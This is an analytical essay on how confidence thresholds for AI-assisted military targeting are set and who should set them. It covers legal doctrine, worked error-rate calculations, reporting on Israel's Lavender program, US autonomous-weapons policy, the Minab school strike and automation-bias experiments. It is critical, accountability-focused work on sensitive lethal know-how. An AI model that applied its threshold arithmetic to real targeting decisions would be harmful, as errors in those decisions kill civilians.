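Schmitt and Schauss don't propose these numbers or name a threshold, and they warn against applying the formula mechanically. But they do accept that an attack on enemy command and control may be justified despite a significant likelihood of misidentification, and nothing in the formula stops the threshold from falling below 50%. An army could then strike a man for resembling somebody important, even though he is probably a civilian. A civilian who resembles somebody important would have less protection than an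 equally innocent one who resembles a private.

The analogy with civilian deaths near a target is also weaker than it looks. The law allows an attacker to weigh military advantage against those deaths only after identifying a lawful target, and no advantage permits a deliberate attack on a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss could reply that a mistaken attack isn't deliberate, and that the British exception for preserving the military situation shows that states weigh military stakes when in doubt. The exception is reasonable evidence for some sliding scale. The ICRC's list is weaker evidence because it includes urgency and the harm from mistakes but not the value of the target as such.

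### A floor under the sliding scale

The law professor Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss summarize, also lets the required certainty vary, but never fall below what he calls reasonable belief. The attacker must be convinced that the person is a lawful target. The evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be substantial enough to justify forming any belief at all.

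Above the floor, the required certainty depends on what would happen if the attacker held fire. In Haque's example, a soldier sees three armed men. If they currently threaten nobody, the soldier needs the highest of three levels of certainty before attacking. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, the middle level is enough, and if they seem about to attack many more, reasonable belief is enough. Haque's main moral premise is that killing an innocent person is worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill an innocent person.

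Schmitt and Schauss object that this imports ideas from outside the law. The objection has some merit, since the states that drafted the treaty did not agree on any such premise. But Haque also relies on the rule of doubt and the duty to take feasible precautions, and a minimum level of certainty fits the words "in case of doubt" better than a formula that allows an attack on someone who is probably a civilian.

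The minimum certainty requirement is hardest to defend when the stakes are extreme. Suppose a truck is heading for a crowded market, there is a 45% chance that it carries a bomb, and the bomb would kill fifty people. Holding fire means about 22 expected deaths, while destroying the truck means about half an expected death of an innocent driver. Haque's rule forbids the attack because the evidence that the truck carries a bomb doesn't clearly outweigh the evidence that it doesn't. A defender of the rule must say that the driver's probable innocence protects him even when so many others are at risk. Many people would accept that if one or two lives were at stake, but fewer would if it were fifty.

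Haque's premise can also produce a threshold without a floor, an approach associated with the philosopher Seth Lazar. On this view, the difference between killing and letting die raises the cost ratio by some factor, as in the earlier example where doubling the weight of a wrong strike moved the threshold from 83% to 91%. But nobody has shown how large the factor is, and any finite factor is outweighed when enough lives are at risk. In the truck example, even a factor of ten would allow the attack. People who find that unacceptable need something like Haque's floor as well. Others would shrink the factor for soldiers defending their own population, because soldiers have a duty to protect those people and can't treat their deaths as merely allowed.

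### Can a legal standard become a number?

Schmitt and Schauss also describe a proposal by Geoffrey Corn that comes closer to a scale, based on the tiers of proof that American courts use for police searches. An attack on ordinary enemy soldiers and equipment would need reasonable suspicion, an attack on an object normally used by civilians would need probable cause, and an attack on a civilian who seems to be taking part in the fighting would need a preponderance of the evidence. Strikes on unconventional targets far from active hostilities would need something like clear and convincing proof. Only preponderance of the evidence has an obvious numerical equivalent, a probability above 50%, which is lower than many people would expect for killing somebody who may be a civilian.

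*Cutting the Cord* (Trsek, 2014), a research paper by an Air Force officer, proposes that commanders program a minimum confidence for each type of target, below which a weapon would not fire. Responsibility would move up to whoever accepted the risk. Political leaders could also impose the same minimum on every weapon, which they can't do with soldiers. Trsek recommends this for aircraft and vehicles, which machines recognize better than they recognize a fighter in civilian clothes.

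A single confidence figure may not show how many of the objects a weapon attacks will be civilian. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that correctly identifies 99% of enemy armored vehicles but also mistakes one in ten school buses for armored vehicles. In an area with nine buses for every armored vehicle, almost half of the objects it attacked would be buses. Trumbull suggests that, without changing the threshold, the operator could launch the drone at night, when buses are empty, keep it 500 feet from schools, and give it a smaller warhead. These steps change which objects the drone encounters and how much harm a mistake would do. Trumbull holds that humans must make the legal judgments behind them and cannot delegate those judgments.

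A number therefore can't replace the legal standard. Reasonableness depends on what else the attacker could have found out, which no score measures. Haque's second condition concerns how much evidence there is, so a score of 85% from one blurred frame may fail it even though the same score from a week of observation passes. But a weapon that fires on its own needs a threshold even if nobody can derive one from the law. A commander who sets it for a particular weapon, area and type of target, as a minimum that must be met before any other legal test is applied, can at least explain the choice afterward.

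### An 85% score and an hour to spare

Suppose a drone films a man loading long tubes into a truck beside a farmhouse, with nobody else nearby. The classifier gives an 85% probability that he is a fighter moving mortar tubes rather than a farmer moving irrigation pipe. The drone can stay for another hour, and the truck's destination would show which he is.

The commander should first ask where the 85% comes from. If the developer trained the classifier on equal numbers of fighters and farmers, and only one in ten men who load tubes in this district is a fighter, the corrected probability is 39%. Every position except an unrestricted sliding scale would then forbid the strike. The rest of the example assumes that 85% is right for this district.

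If waiting endangers nobody and the man is unlikely to get away, another hour of watching is feasible, so Article 57 requires the commander to wait. Nobody then has to decide whether a 15% chance of killing a farmer is "substantial doubt".

Waiting is usually risky, because the truck may disappear under trees or the man may fire the mortar. If waiting the hour would settle his identity, striking now has an expected cost of 15% times the cost ratio, and waiting has an expected cost of 85% times the chance of losing him. The table shows how high that chance must be before an immediate strike has the lower expected cost.

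| Cost ratio (false positive : miss) | Chance of losing him that would favor striking now |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | above 18% |
| 2 : 1 | above 35% |
| 4 : 1 | above 71% |
| 9 : 1 | none |

A commander who thinks killing a farmer is no worse than losing a fighter should still wait unless the chance of losing him is above 18%. If killing a farmer is four times as bad, the threshold for striking is 80%, so a machine using it would fire immediately at 85% certainty, although waiting is better unless the man is very likely to escape. If the hour's wait would clear only half of the innocent men, each figure in the table halves. At 9 to 1, striking now would then be better than waiting if the chance of losing him was above 79%, but only for a commander determined to strike anyone the hour didn't clear. At that ratio, not striking at all is better than striking at 85% certainty.

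If the hour passes and the probability is still 85%, the scholars disagree. With a cost ratio of 9 to 1 for an ordinary fighter, Schmitt and Schauss's formula gives a threshold of 90%, so the commander holds fire. If the man is twice as valuable a target, the threshold falls to 82% and the commander may strike. If the enemy would also probably replace him quickly, so that his death has only half the chance of achieving its purpose, the threshold returns to 90%. Haque would probably demand more than 85%, because the man threatens nobody at the moment. A cost ratio of 10 to 1, based on the difference between killing and letting die, gives a threshold of 91%.

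If the man sets up the tubes and aims them at a village, all three approaches would allow a strike. The danger is now immediate, and the tubes are much more likely to be weapons, because a farmer would have no reason to aim irrigation pipes.

### The idealized soldier

All of these standards were written for human attackers. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons hold machines to a standard that humans don't meet. The critics, he says, imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger, but decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists. He therefore thinks machines' mistakes should be compared with those of real soldiers, and he expects machines to make fewer eventually.

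*Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, attributes nearly half of the civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan to human misidentification. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost. The paper also cites an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands, so an armed soldier may mistake the sickles of women cutting grass for rifles.

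These are good reasons to doubt that a human is automatically safer. But Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that nobody has compared soldiers and machines systematically, so the claim that machines will do better is a prediction. Which human to compare with the machine also depends on the decision. A frightened soldier with half a second to decide is a fair comparison for a weapon that must fire that quickly, but the commander watching the farmhouse has an hour, other sources and no fear of being shot. A machine's errors can also spread further than a soldier's. Trsek, who favors autonomous weapons, concedes that a mistake in how programmers encode the rules could have widespread effects.

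Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, objected that a machine, however accurate, cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, and that a human being should "decide afresh" each time. Heller replies that an autonomous weapon doesn't decide anything, because it carries out targeting rules given to it by people who have decided to kill. This answers the charge that a machine has taken the decision from humans, but it doesn't meet Heyns's demand for a fresh decision in each case, since the people who programmed the weapon never saw the man with the tubes. They did choose the probability at which it would kill him, so on Heller's account they must justify it.

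## Who sets the threshold in military targeting

A commander who sets the confidence level required before a weapon fires is only one of the people who determine how many civilians it will kill. If an army builds software that searches phone records for enemy fighters, somebody decides at five points how many civilians the army will treat as fighters in order to miss fewer real ones.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What it fixes | Record it can leave |
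|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and training data | Intelligence staff and data scientists | Who counts as a fighter | Labeled data and the labelers' instructions |
| Loss function and default threshold | Developer | How heavily training penalizes each error, and where the setting starts | Source code |
| Acceptance test | Military testers | What counts as an error, and how many are tolerable | Test report |
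| Operating threshold | Commander or staff officers | How many people the software flags today | Log of settings |
| Rules of engagement | Political leaders, senior commanders and their lawyers | What checks come before a strike, and how many bystanders may die | Written orders, usually secret |

The loss function is the least visible of these. It is the total penalty for mistakes that the software tries to reduce during training. If the developer penalizes missing a fighter ten times as heavily as flagging a civilian, the software will learn to overstate the odds that a person is a fighter by a factor of ten. A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, will then correspond to true odds of 9 to 10, a probability of 47%. A commander who sets the threshold at 0.9 and expects 90% certainty will strike some people who are more likely to be civilians than fighters. The commander will probably never see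 the line of code that sets this weighting, and testers will notice its effect only if they check the scores' calibration.

### Lavender's movable bar

The best-documented case is Lavender, a program the Israeli army has used in Gaza. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, and spoke anonymously.

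According to these officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and rated almost every person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and people who resembled them got higher ratings. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests features for such a machine, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

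The threshold for becoming a target changed. A senior officer, whom the investigation calls B., said the list reached 37,000 people at its peak, but the number kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar". On days when the officers ran out of people with high enough ratings, they attacked people with lower ones, while their superiors shouted at them for more targets. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defense workers. Another officer said he decided on his own to add about 1,200 people to the software that tracked when targets came home, because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision, and said senior commanders did not make such decisions.

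The choice of labels had already widened the group at risk. A source who worked with the data scientists said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers in the training data. A model trained on such examples gives high ratings to civilians with similar communication patterns, so raising the threshold may not exclude them.

### What the 10% error figure means

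About two weeks into the war, according to the investigation, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind each name. The check served as the system's acceptance test, and it measured precision. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list of 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people.

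The 10% can't be a false positive rate, because marking 10% of Gaza's non-militants would have put more than 220,000 innocent people on Lavender's list. Wrongly marking 3,700 people corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.16%. The risk of being wrongly marked would be uneven, because officers rejected any target who turned out to be a woman. If men and older boys make up about a quarter of the population and account for all the errors, roughly 1 in 150 innocent men and older boys was on the list.

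There are several reasons to think the true share of errors was higher than 10%.

The error rate depends partly on how an error is defined. The sample tested affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, police and ministries. B. used a different standard, describing the other 10% as people who did not belong to the military wing. If one in ten of the people the checkers counted as correct held only a civilian job under Hamas, precision for members of the military wing would be 81%, and about 7,000 of the 37,000 would be errors. A source critical of the system called the boundary vague and asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, is an operative.

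Lavender's reported accuracy figure applies only to the threshold in use when officers drew the sample, which the investigation doesn't report. If Gaza had 40,000 militants and Lavender's ratings had a d′ of 3, a threshold that marked 20,000 people would give a precision of 90%. Lowering it to mark 37,000 would add 8,300 militants and 8,700 civilians, and precision would fall to 71%. The person with the lowest rating on the longer list would have about a one-in-three chance of being a militant. By the cost-ratio rule, officers who struck that person would be treating the killing of a civilian as about half as bad as missing a junior militant.

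The figure also covers only mistakes about who a person was. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones, because a militant might give his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, who could then be killed at home. If the checkers confirmed only that the registered owner belonged to Hamas, they would have counted such a case as correct. The sample size matters less, though if it was 300 people, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14% because of sampling error alone.

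### The army's denial

The Israeli army rejects this account. IDF (2024), a statement last updated on October 19, 2026, describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organizes existing intelligence about members of armed groups. According to the statement, the database is not a list of people the army may attack, and the army can't identify someone as a target only because he is in it. Under army procedure, a trained analyst identifies each target, an authorized intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In a reply to The Guardian that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the army also denied using any AI system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist.

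The army's and the officers' accounts conflict less than they seem to. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. It denies that software selects targets by itself, and the officers did not allege exactly that either. They said that people approved the machine's choices after a check lasting seconds, which established only that the target was male. The army's statement describes its rules, which require an independent examination, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of a war, so both accounts could be true.

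The ratings are harder to reconcile with the army's description of Lavender, because a database that only cross-references sources doesn't need a score from 1 to 100. In 2023, before the war, an officer called "Col. Yoav", who led Unit 8200's data science center, gave a lecture about software that compared Palestinians with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that people made the final decisions. The footage is good evidence that the army had scored people and chosen a cut-off, but weaker evidence about Lavender, which he did not name. He said that the army first used the system he described in May 2021, whereas Abraham's sources said that the army developed Lavender for the current war.

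The officers' account has weaknesses. The Guardian's report relied on the same sources, so it isn't independent confirmation. The dates are also hard to reconcile, because officers said the army approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks into the war, but one officer, E., said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. Still, six people with first-hand experience described the same practice, some of them while defending it, and the army's statement gives no figures on how often analysts rejected a name. Army records of the sample check and of when the threshold changed, if they exist, would settle much of the dispute.

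*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. According to NZ Herald, a former senior military official said that reports to Israel's senior leadership didn't show whether the intelligence came from analysts or AI.

### The number of civilians in the house

Lavender's threshold determined who could be a target, and a separate limit on civilian deaths determined whether officers could bomb a target's house with his family inside. Two sources told +972 that in the early weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said the allowance fell from 15 to 5 after the first week and then rose again. The army replied that it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

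The allowance works as a threshold only if officers know how many people are in the house, but they relied on an estimate. According to Just Security, the army compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each area with prewar levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers typically didn't watch a house to check who was there. They assumed its residents had left at the same rate as the rest of the area, so if half of a neighborhood had gone, they counted a house with ten residents as holding five people.

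This method is reasonable for predicting how many people remain in a district but misleading for a single house. Families often flee together, so when half of a neighborhood has left, a house that normally holds ten people may well contain ten or none. The average is five, but a commander with an allowance of five would be wrong about nearly every house. The method would also have underestimated the number of people in the houses that officers bombed. They bombed a house when tracking software indicated that the target had come home, and a man is more likely to sleep at home if his family has stayed, so the typical number inside would have been closer to ten than to five. Some houses also held people who had fled other areas. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it, according to Green Social Thought's repost of the investigation.

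The number of bystander deaths allowed per strike can matter far more than the rating threshold. Suppose a strike kills 15 bystanders and its target has a 90% chance of being a militant. The expected number of civilian deaths is 15.1, because there is a 10% chance that the target is also a civilian. If all civilian lives count equally, the strike is justified only if killing one junior militant is worth about 17 civilian lives. Raising the probability to 99% lowers that figure only to about 15. An audit of Lavender's accuracy alone would miss most of the harm that the policy allowed.

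The officers also said the army stopped collecting the evidence that could have exposed these errors. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. In this war they dropped the check for junior targets to save time, so the army didn't know whether those strikes had killed the intended target.

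### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets American policy on autonomous weapons and replaced a 2012 version. It covers semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't set an error rate or a minimum probability, so the people who build, test and use each weapon decide those.

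A Pentagon official has said that a human is always in the loop, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may describe current practice, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor contains the phrase "human in the loop". It requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, but officials can waive the review for urgent military need. Breaking Defense reports that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through a review. DefenseScoop (2023) reports that the Pentagon was unwilling to discuss its reviews after the directive was revised that year.

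The directive also doesn't treat a program like Lavender as an autonomous weapon if officers approve each name, however little they check. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition to software that selects targets and directs weapons. This would cover systems that send orders to drones, but an army could still keep a recommendation program outside the rules by having an officer click "approve".

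The directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of June 5 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum aims to speed up adoption and also requires systems to be reliable and controllable. Public reporting doesn't establish whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, and a 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* still lists the January 2023 version as the latest. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, including by systems that recommend targets (Gallego, 2026).

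Congress has focused on records. In June 2026, a Senate committee approved a framework under which autonomous weapons would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A separate measure, summarized by the policy database AGORA, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason. Neither measure sets a threshold, but a record of the "logic" of target selection ought to include the score, the threshold and the name of whoever set it, which is much more than is known about Lavender.

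In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects don't always follow the department's own guidelines closely (NPR, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Responsibility is also about to move, because the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which an internal memo aims to have operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command could set and log thresholds consistently for every service, but it could also lower them all at once.

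### Maven and the Minab school

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources for American targeting staff. According to *Defining Autonomy*, the Pentagon made it a formal program of record in March 2026. By then the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At that pace, even a 1% error rate would mean ten wrong targets a day.

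One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Nobody has publicly established that a classifier made an error, or that any score or threshold played a part.

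Different people would be at fault depending on which reported cause was correct. If the intelligence was out of date, the fault lay in the records. A classifier that relied on an old entry describing the building as military could have given it a high score. In that case, a stricter threshold might not have saved the school, but an expiry date on intelligence might have. If somebody ignored a warning, the fault lay with whoever had the authority to stop the strike. If staff trusted the software too readily, the fault lay in the checks that the rules of engagement required.

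Even a supplier may not know whether its model contributed to the strike. Maven reportedly ran Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

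### The United Nations talks

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

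Much of the argument has been about wording. The Cove, an Australian Army professional website, compares the phrases in use. Britain's military requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". None of these phrases sets a number, so an army could satisfy any of them with a threshold of 60% or 99%. The rule of doubt in the law of war doesn't set a number either. The new text could still require states to test a weapon's error rates in the conditions where they plan to use it and to record the settings they choose. States could accept this duty more easily than a common threshold, which would be too strict for a missile interceptor or too lax for a weapon that targets people.

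The scope of the rules may matter more than their wording. If they cover only weapons that attack without human approval, they won't apply to Lavender as either the army or its critics describe it, or to Maven if a person approves each strike.

### Who should choose

Commanders have the best claim to set the threshold day to day. They know whether a street is full of refugees, whether their troops are under fire and whether the camera is working, and the law already holds them responsible for the attack. But officers who used Lavender described what can happen when nothing limits that discretion. They lowered the threshold because they had run out of targets, a reason unrelated to how bad it is to kill a civilian. B. trusted the statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because "the machine did it coldly". But people in the same state of grief and anger had chosen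 the threshold, which the machine then applied to tens of thousands of people.

A legislature can decide more calmly, in public, and before a war starts. Its members answer to the soldiers' families and to the taxpayers who pay for the weapons, so it can legitimately decide how much risk its own troops should accept to spare civilians. But it can't adjust a setting overnight, and a published threshold could help an enemy learn which behavior keeps a fighter's score just below it. A legislature could avoid most of this second problem by publishing the cost ratio and keeping the resulting threshold scores secret. An enemy gains little from knowing that an army treats a wrongful killing as ten times as bad as a miss. A more serious weakness is that the people the weapon might kill by mistake usually can't vote for the legislature's members.

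An independent regulator could compare settings across units, notice a threshold that drops whenever targets run short, and resist pressure from a particular campaign. It would need access to secret data and the power to order changes. The British police chiefs who raised their face-search threshold to reduce bias, then reversed the decision a month later, had good technical advice that nobody could make them follow. The American congressional watchdog can likewise report a failure at the Pentagon but can't order a setting changed. Armies would object that a regulator who has never commanded troops shouldn't decide how much danger they face. This is a strong objection to a regulator setting the cost ratio, but it has much less force if the regulator only checks whether a unit kept to the ratio it had declared.

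People in the targeted area have the strongest moral claim to set the threshold, because false positives can kill them. In ordinary public policy, a government that exposed people to a lethal risk would at least have to consult them. An attacker can't poll a city it is bombing, and some residents would answer as supporters of the enemy. Many would also want protection from the fighters whom a strict threshold spares. Their interests can be represented indirectly in treaty talks, where governments whose territory is more likely to become a battlefield negotiate alongside those that build the weapons. A government would have a reason to choose a minimum standard carefully if it agreed that the same standard would apply to attacks on its own towns.

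Another proposal is to let the public decide how much risk to tolerate. A citizens' assembly could hear from soldiers, lawyers and survivors of mistaken strikes, and then state how many fighters it would let escape to avoid killing one civilian. Its answer would have a legitimacy that a programmer's default lacks, and its members would not need to understand software. But the answer could depend heavily on how the organizers framed the question. People who accept a 90% threshold might recoil if told that it could wrongly mark 3,700 people. An assembly that met in the weeks after a massacre would probably choose differently from one in peacetime, and one drawn only from the attacking country would represent only one side.

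Organizers could reduce these faults by holding the assembly before a war, presenting the same choice as a ratio, a rate and a number of deaths, and asking members to apply their answer to their own citizens too. In Gaza, for example, a house could have held Israeli hostages whom the estimate of residents didn't count, because Hamas had abducted about 240 people in October 2023. A panel that would allow the deaths of 15 unknown people in a house, but not if a hostage might be inside, would have to explain the difference.

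The most defensible arrangement is for the legislature to set the cost ratio and a minimum probability, informed by public deliberation and bound by whatever the treaty talks produce, while commanders remain free to be stricter. A commander who needed to go below the minimum would have to record the reason and who approved it, and an independent inspector would read the log. Keeping the log would take time, and an enemy might steal it. But if Lavender's officers had kept one, it would show on which days they lowered the threshold, who agreed, and whether the reason was a new threat or a shortage of names.

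## What human review adds to a classifier's decision

The Home Office defends a low threshold for face searches by pointing out that trained people check every match, and the Israeli army says an analyst examines every target independently. Both treat the human check as a reason to worry less about the machine's errors. How much the check helps depends mostly on how many of the machine's false positives the reviewer rejects.

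### Two detectors in series

A classifier followed by a human reviewer works as two detectors in a row. The machine flags every case that reaches its threshold, and the reviewer, who has a threshold too, approves some of these flags and rejects the rest. The system's hit rate is the machine's hit rate multiplied by the share of true flags that the reviewer approves. Its false positive rate is the machine's false positive rate multiplied by the share of false flags that the reviewer approves. The review can only remove flags, so an armed man whose score falls below the machine's threshold never reaches the reviewer.

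Suppose a classifier produces 1,000 flags and 100 of them are real targets, a precision of 10%. A careful reviewer who rejects 90% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones approves 90 false flags and 95 true ones, which raises precision to 51%. A lax reviewer who rejects only 10% of the false flags approves 810 of them, so precision is only 11% even if the reviewer keeps every true flag.

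The careful reviewer makes a large difference, but nearly half of the people approved for a strike are still unarmed. Striking all of them makes sense only if the commander thinks killing an unarmed person is about as bad as missing an armed one.

The lax reviewer may be as good as the careful one at telling true flags from false ones. The careful reviewer's rates correspond to a d′ of 2.9, and a reviewer with the same d′ who approved 90% of the false flags would also approve nearly all of the true ones. If the lax reviewer does the same, they only need a higher threshold for approval. A reviewer who approves 90% of the false flags but only 95% of the true ones has a d′ of about 0.4, and needs better information or more time.

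### A second look at the same picture

The reviewer's error rates have to hold for the cases the machine flags, which are harder than ordinary ones. The unarmed men it flags are the ones who look most like armed men, perhaps because they are carrying a long shovel or the camera angle is bad. A reviewer who sees the same image will often make the same mistake.

In the running example, a machine with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 2 would produce about these 1,000 flags in a district with 200 armed men and 39,600 unarmed ones. The reviewer in this example also has a d′ of 2 but uses a threshold of 1, and so would reject 84% of unarmed men in an ordinary test. The table shows what happens to the flags as the reviewer's errors become more like the machine's.

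| Correlation between the two sets of errors | True flags kept | False flags approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 84 | 143 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 94 | 525 | 15% |
| 1 (identical) | 100 | 900 | 10% |

If the reviewer's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the machine's, the reviewer rejects only 42% of the false flags, half what the ordinary test would lead an army to expect. Changing the reviewer's threshold can't fully make up for this. The best possible combination of the two judgments has a d′ of 2.8 if their errors are unrelated, 2.3 if the correlation is 0.5, and 2, the same as the machine alone, if the errors are identical.

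Knowing the machine's verdict can reduce the gain from human review even when the reviewer has separate evidence. Suppose the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the machine's, but the reviewer lowers their threshold from 1 to 0 on learning that the machine has flagged a man. The reviewer then approves 98 true flags and 450 false ones, and precision falls from 37% to 18%. A reviewer who knew that nine in ten flags were false would have no reason to lower the threshold.

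### The best threshold for the pair

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed cockpits, automated factories and power-plant control rooms, where an operator checks alarms from an automatic monitor. They modeled the operator and the monitor as two noisy channels whose errors partly coincide. They showed that the threshold designers usually choose, which gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone, is not the best one for the alarm and the operator together. The pair's performance depends heavily on how the operator responds to alarms, and designers could improve it a lot by setting the threshold to suit the operator's workload.

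The example shows why workload matters. Ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts can spend nearly five minutes on each of 1,000 flags. If the threshold drops from 2 to 1, the machine flags 168 armed men instead of 100, but total flags rise to about 6,400, which leaves 45 seconds for each. Even if the reviewers remain as careful as before, they approve 160 armed men and 628 unarmed ones, and precision falls from 51% to 20%. If haste makes them reject only half of the false flags, they approve more than 3,000 unarmed men.

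Armies often adopt this software so that fewer people can handle more targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a report that 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had over 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. Much of the saving may be in clerical work that can be cut without harm. But if the two groups handled similar numbers of targets, people now spend about a hundredth as much time on each one.

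The share of flags that are correct can also shift the reviewer's own threshold. At the looser setting, fewer than 3% of flags are correct. People become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, so reviewers may reject more of the armed men whom the lower threshold was meant to catch.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Researchers use the term automation bias for relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion for ignoring it when it deserves trust. Both can lead to deaths. In 2003, faults in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, partly blame a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although, as Kahn and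 colleagues recount, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Unlike the second filter in the example, the Vincennes crew could overrule the machine in favor of firing, so their involvement added a way for civilians to be killed.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how well 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, could tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then saw an answer attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their own answer or keep it. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and chose at random whether its answer was right.

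People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a little knowledge, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who did badly in the practice rounds also switched more. These figures measure reliance on the adviser more than excessive reliance, because switching after correct advice is sensible. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to want help.

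Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age who had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer. After adjusting for practice scores and other differences, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8% of the time and civilians 18%. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

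The cadets' results are encouraging evidence that military reviewers can resist bad advice, though they don't show that training is the reason. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the civilians got 52%. The civilians had also taken part three years earlier, before chatbots became common. The cadets were volunteers earning course credit, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

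The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which probably overstates their distrust. The analysis covers 516 rounds, close to the 520 or so expected if it included every easy round with AI advice (five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, with advice in four rounds out of nine). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, so a cadet who was already right and kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

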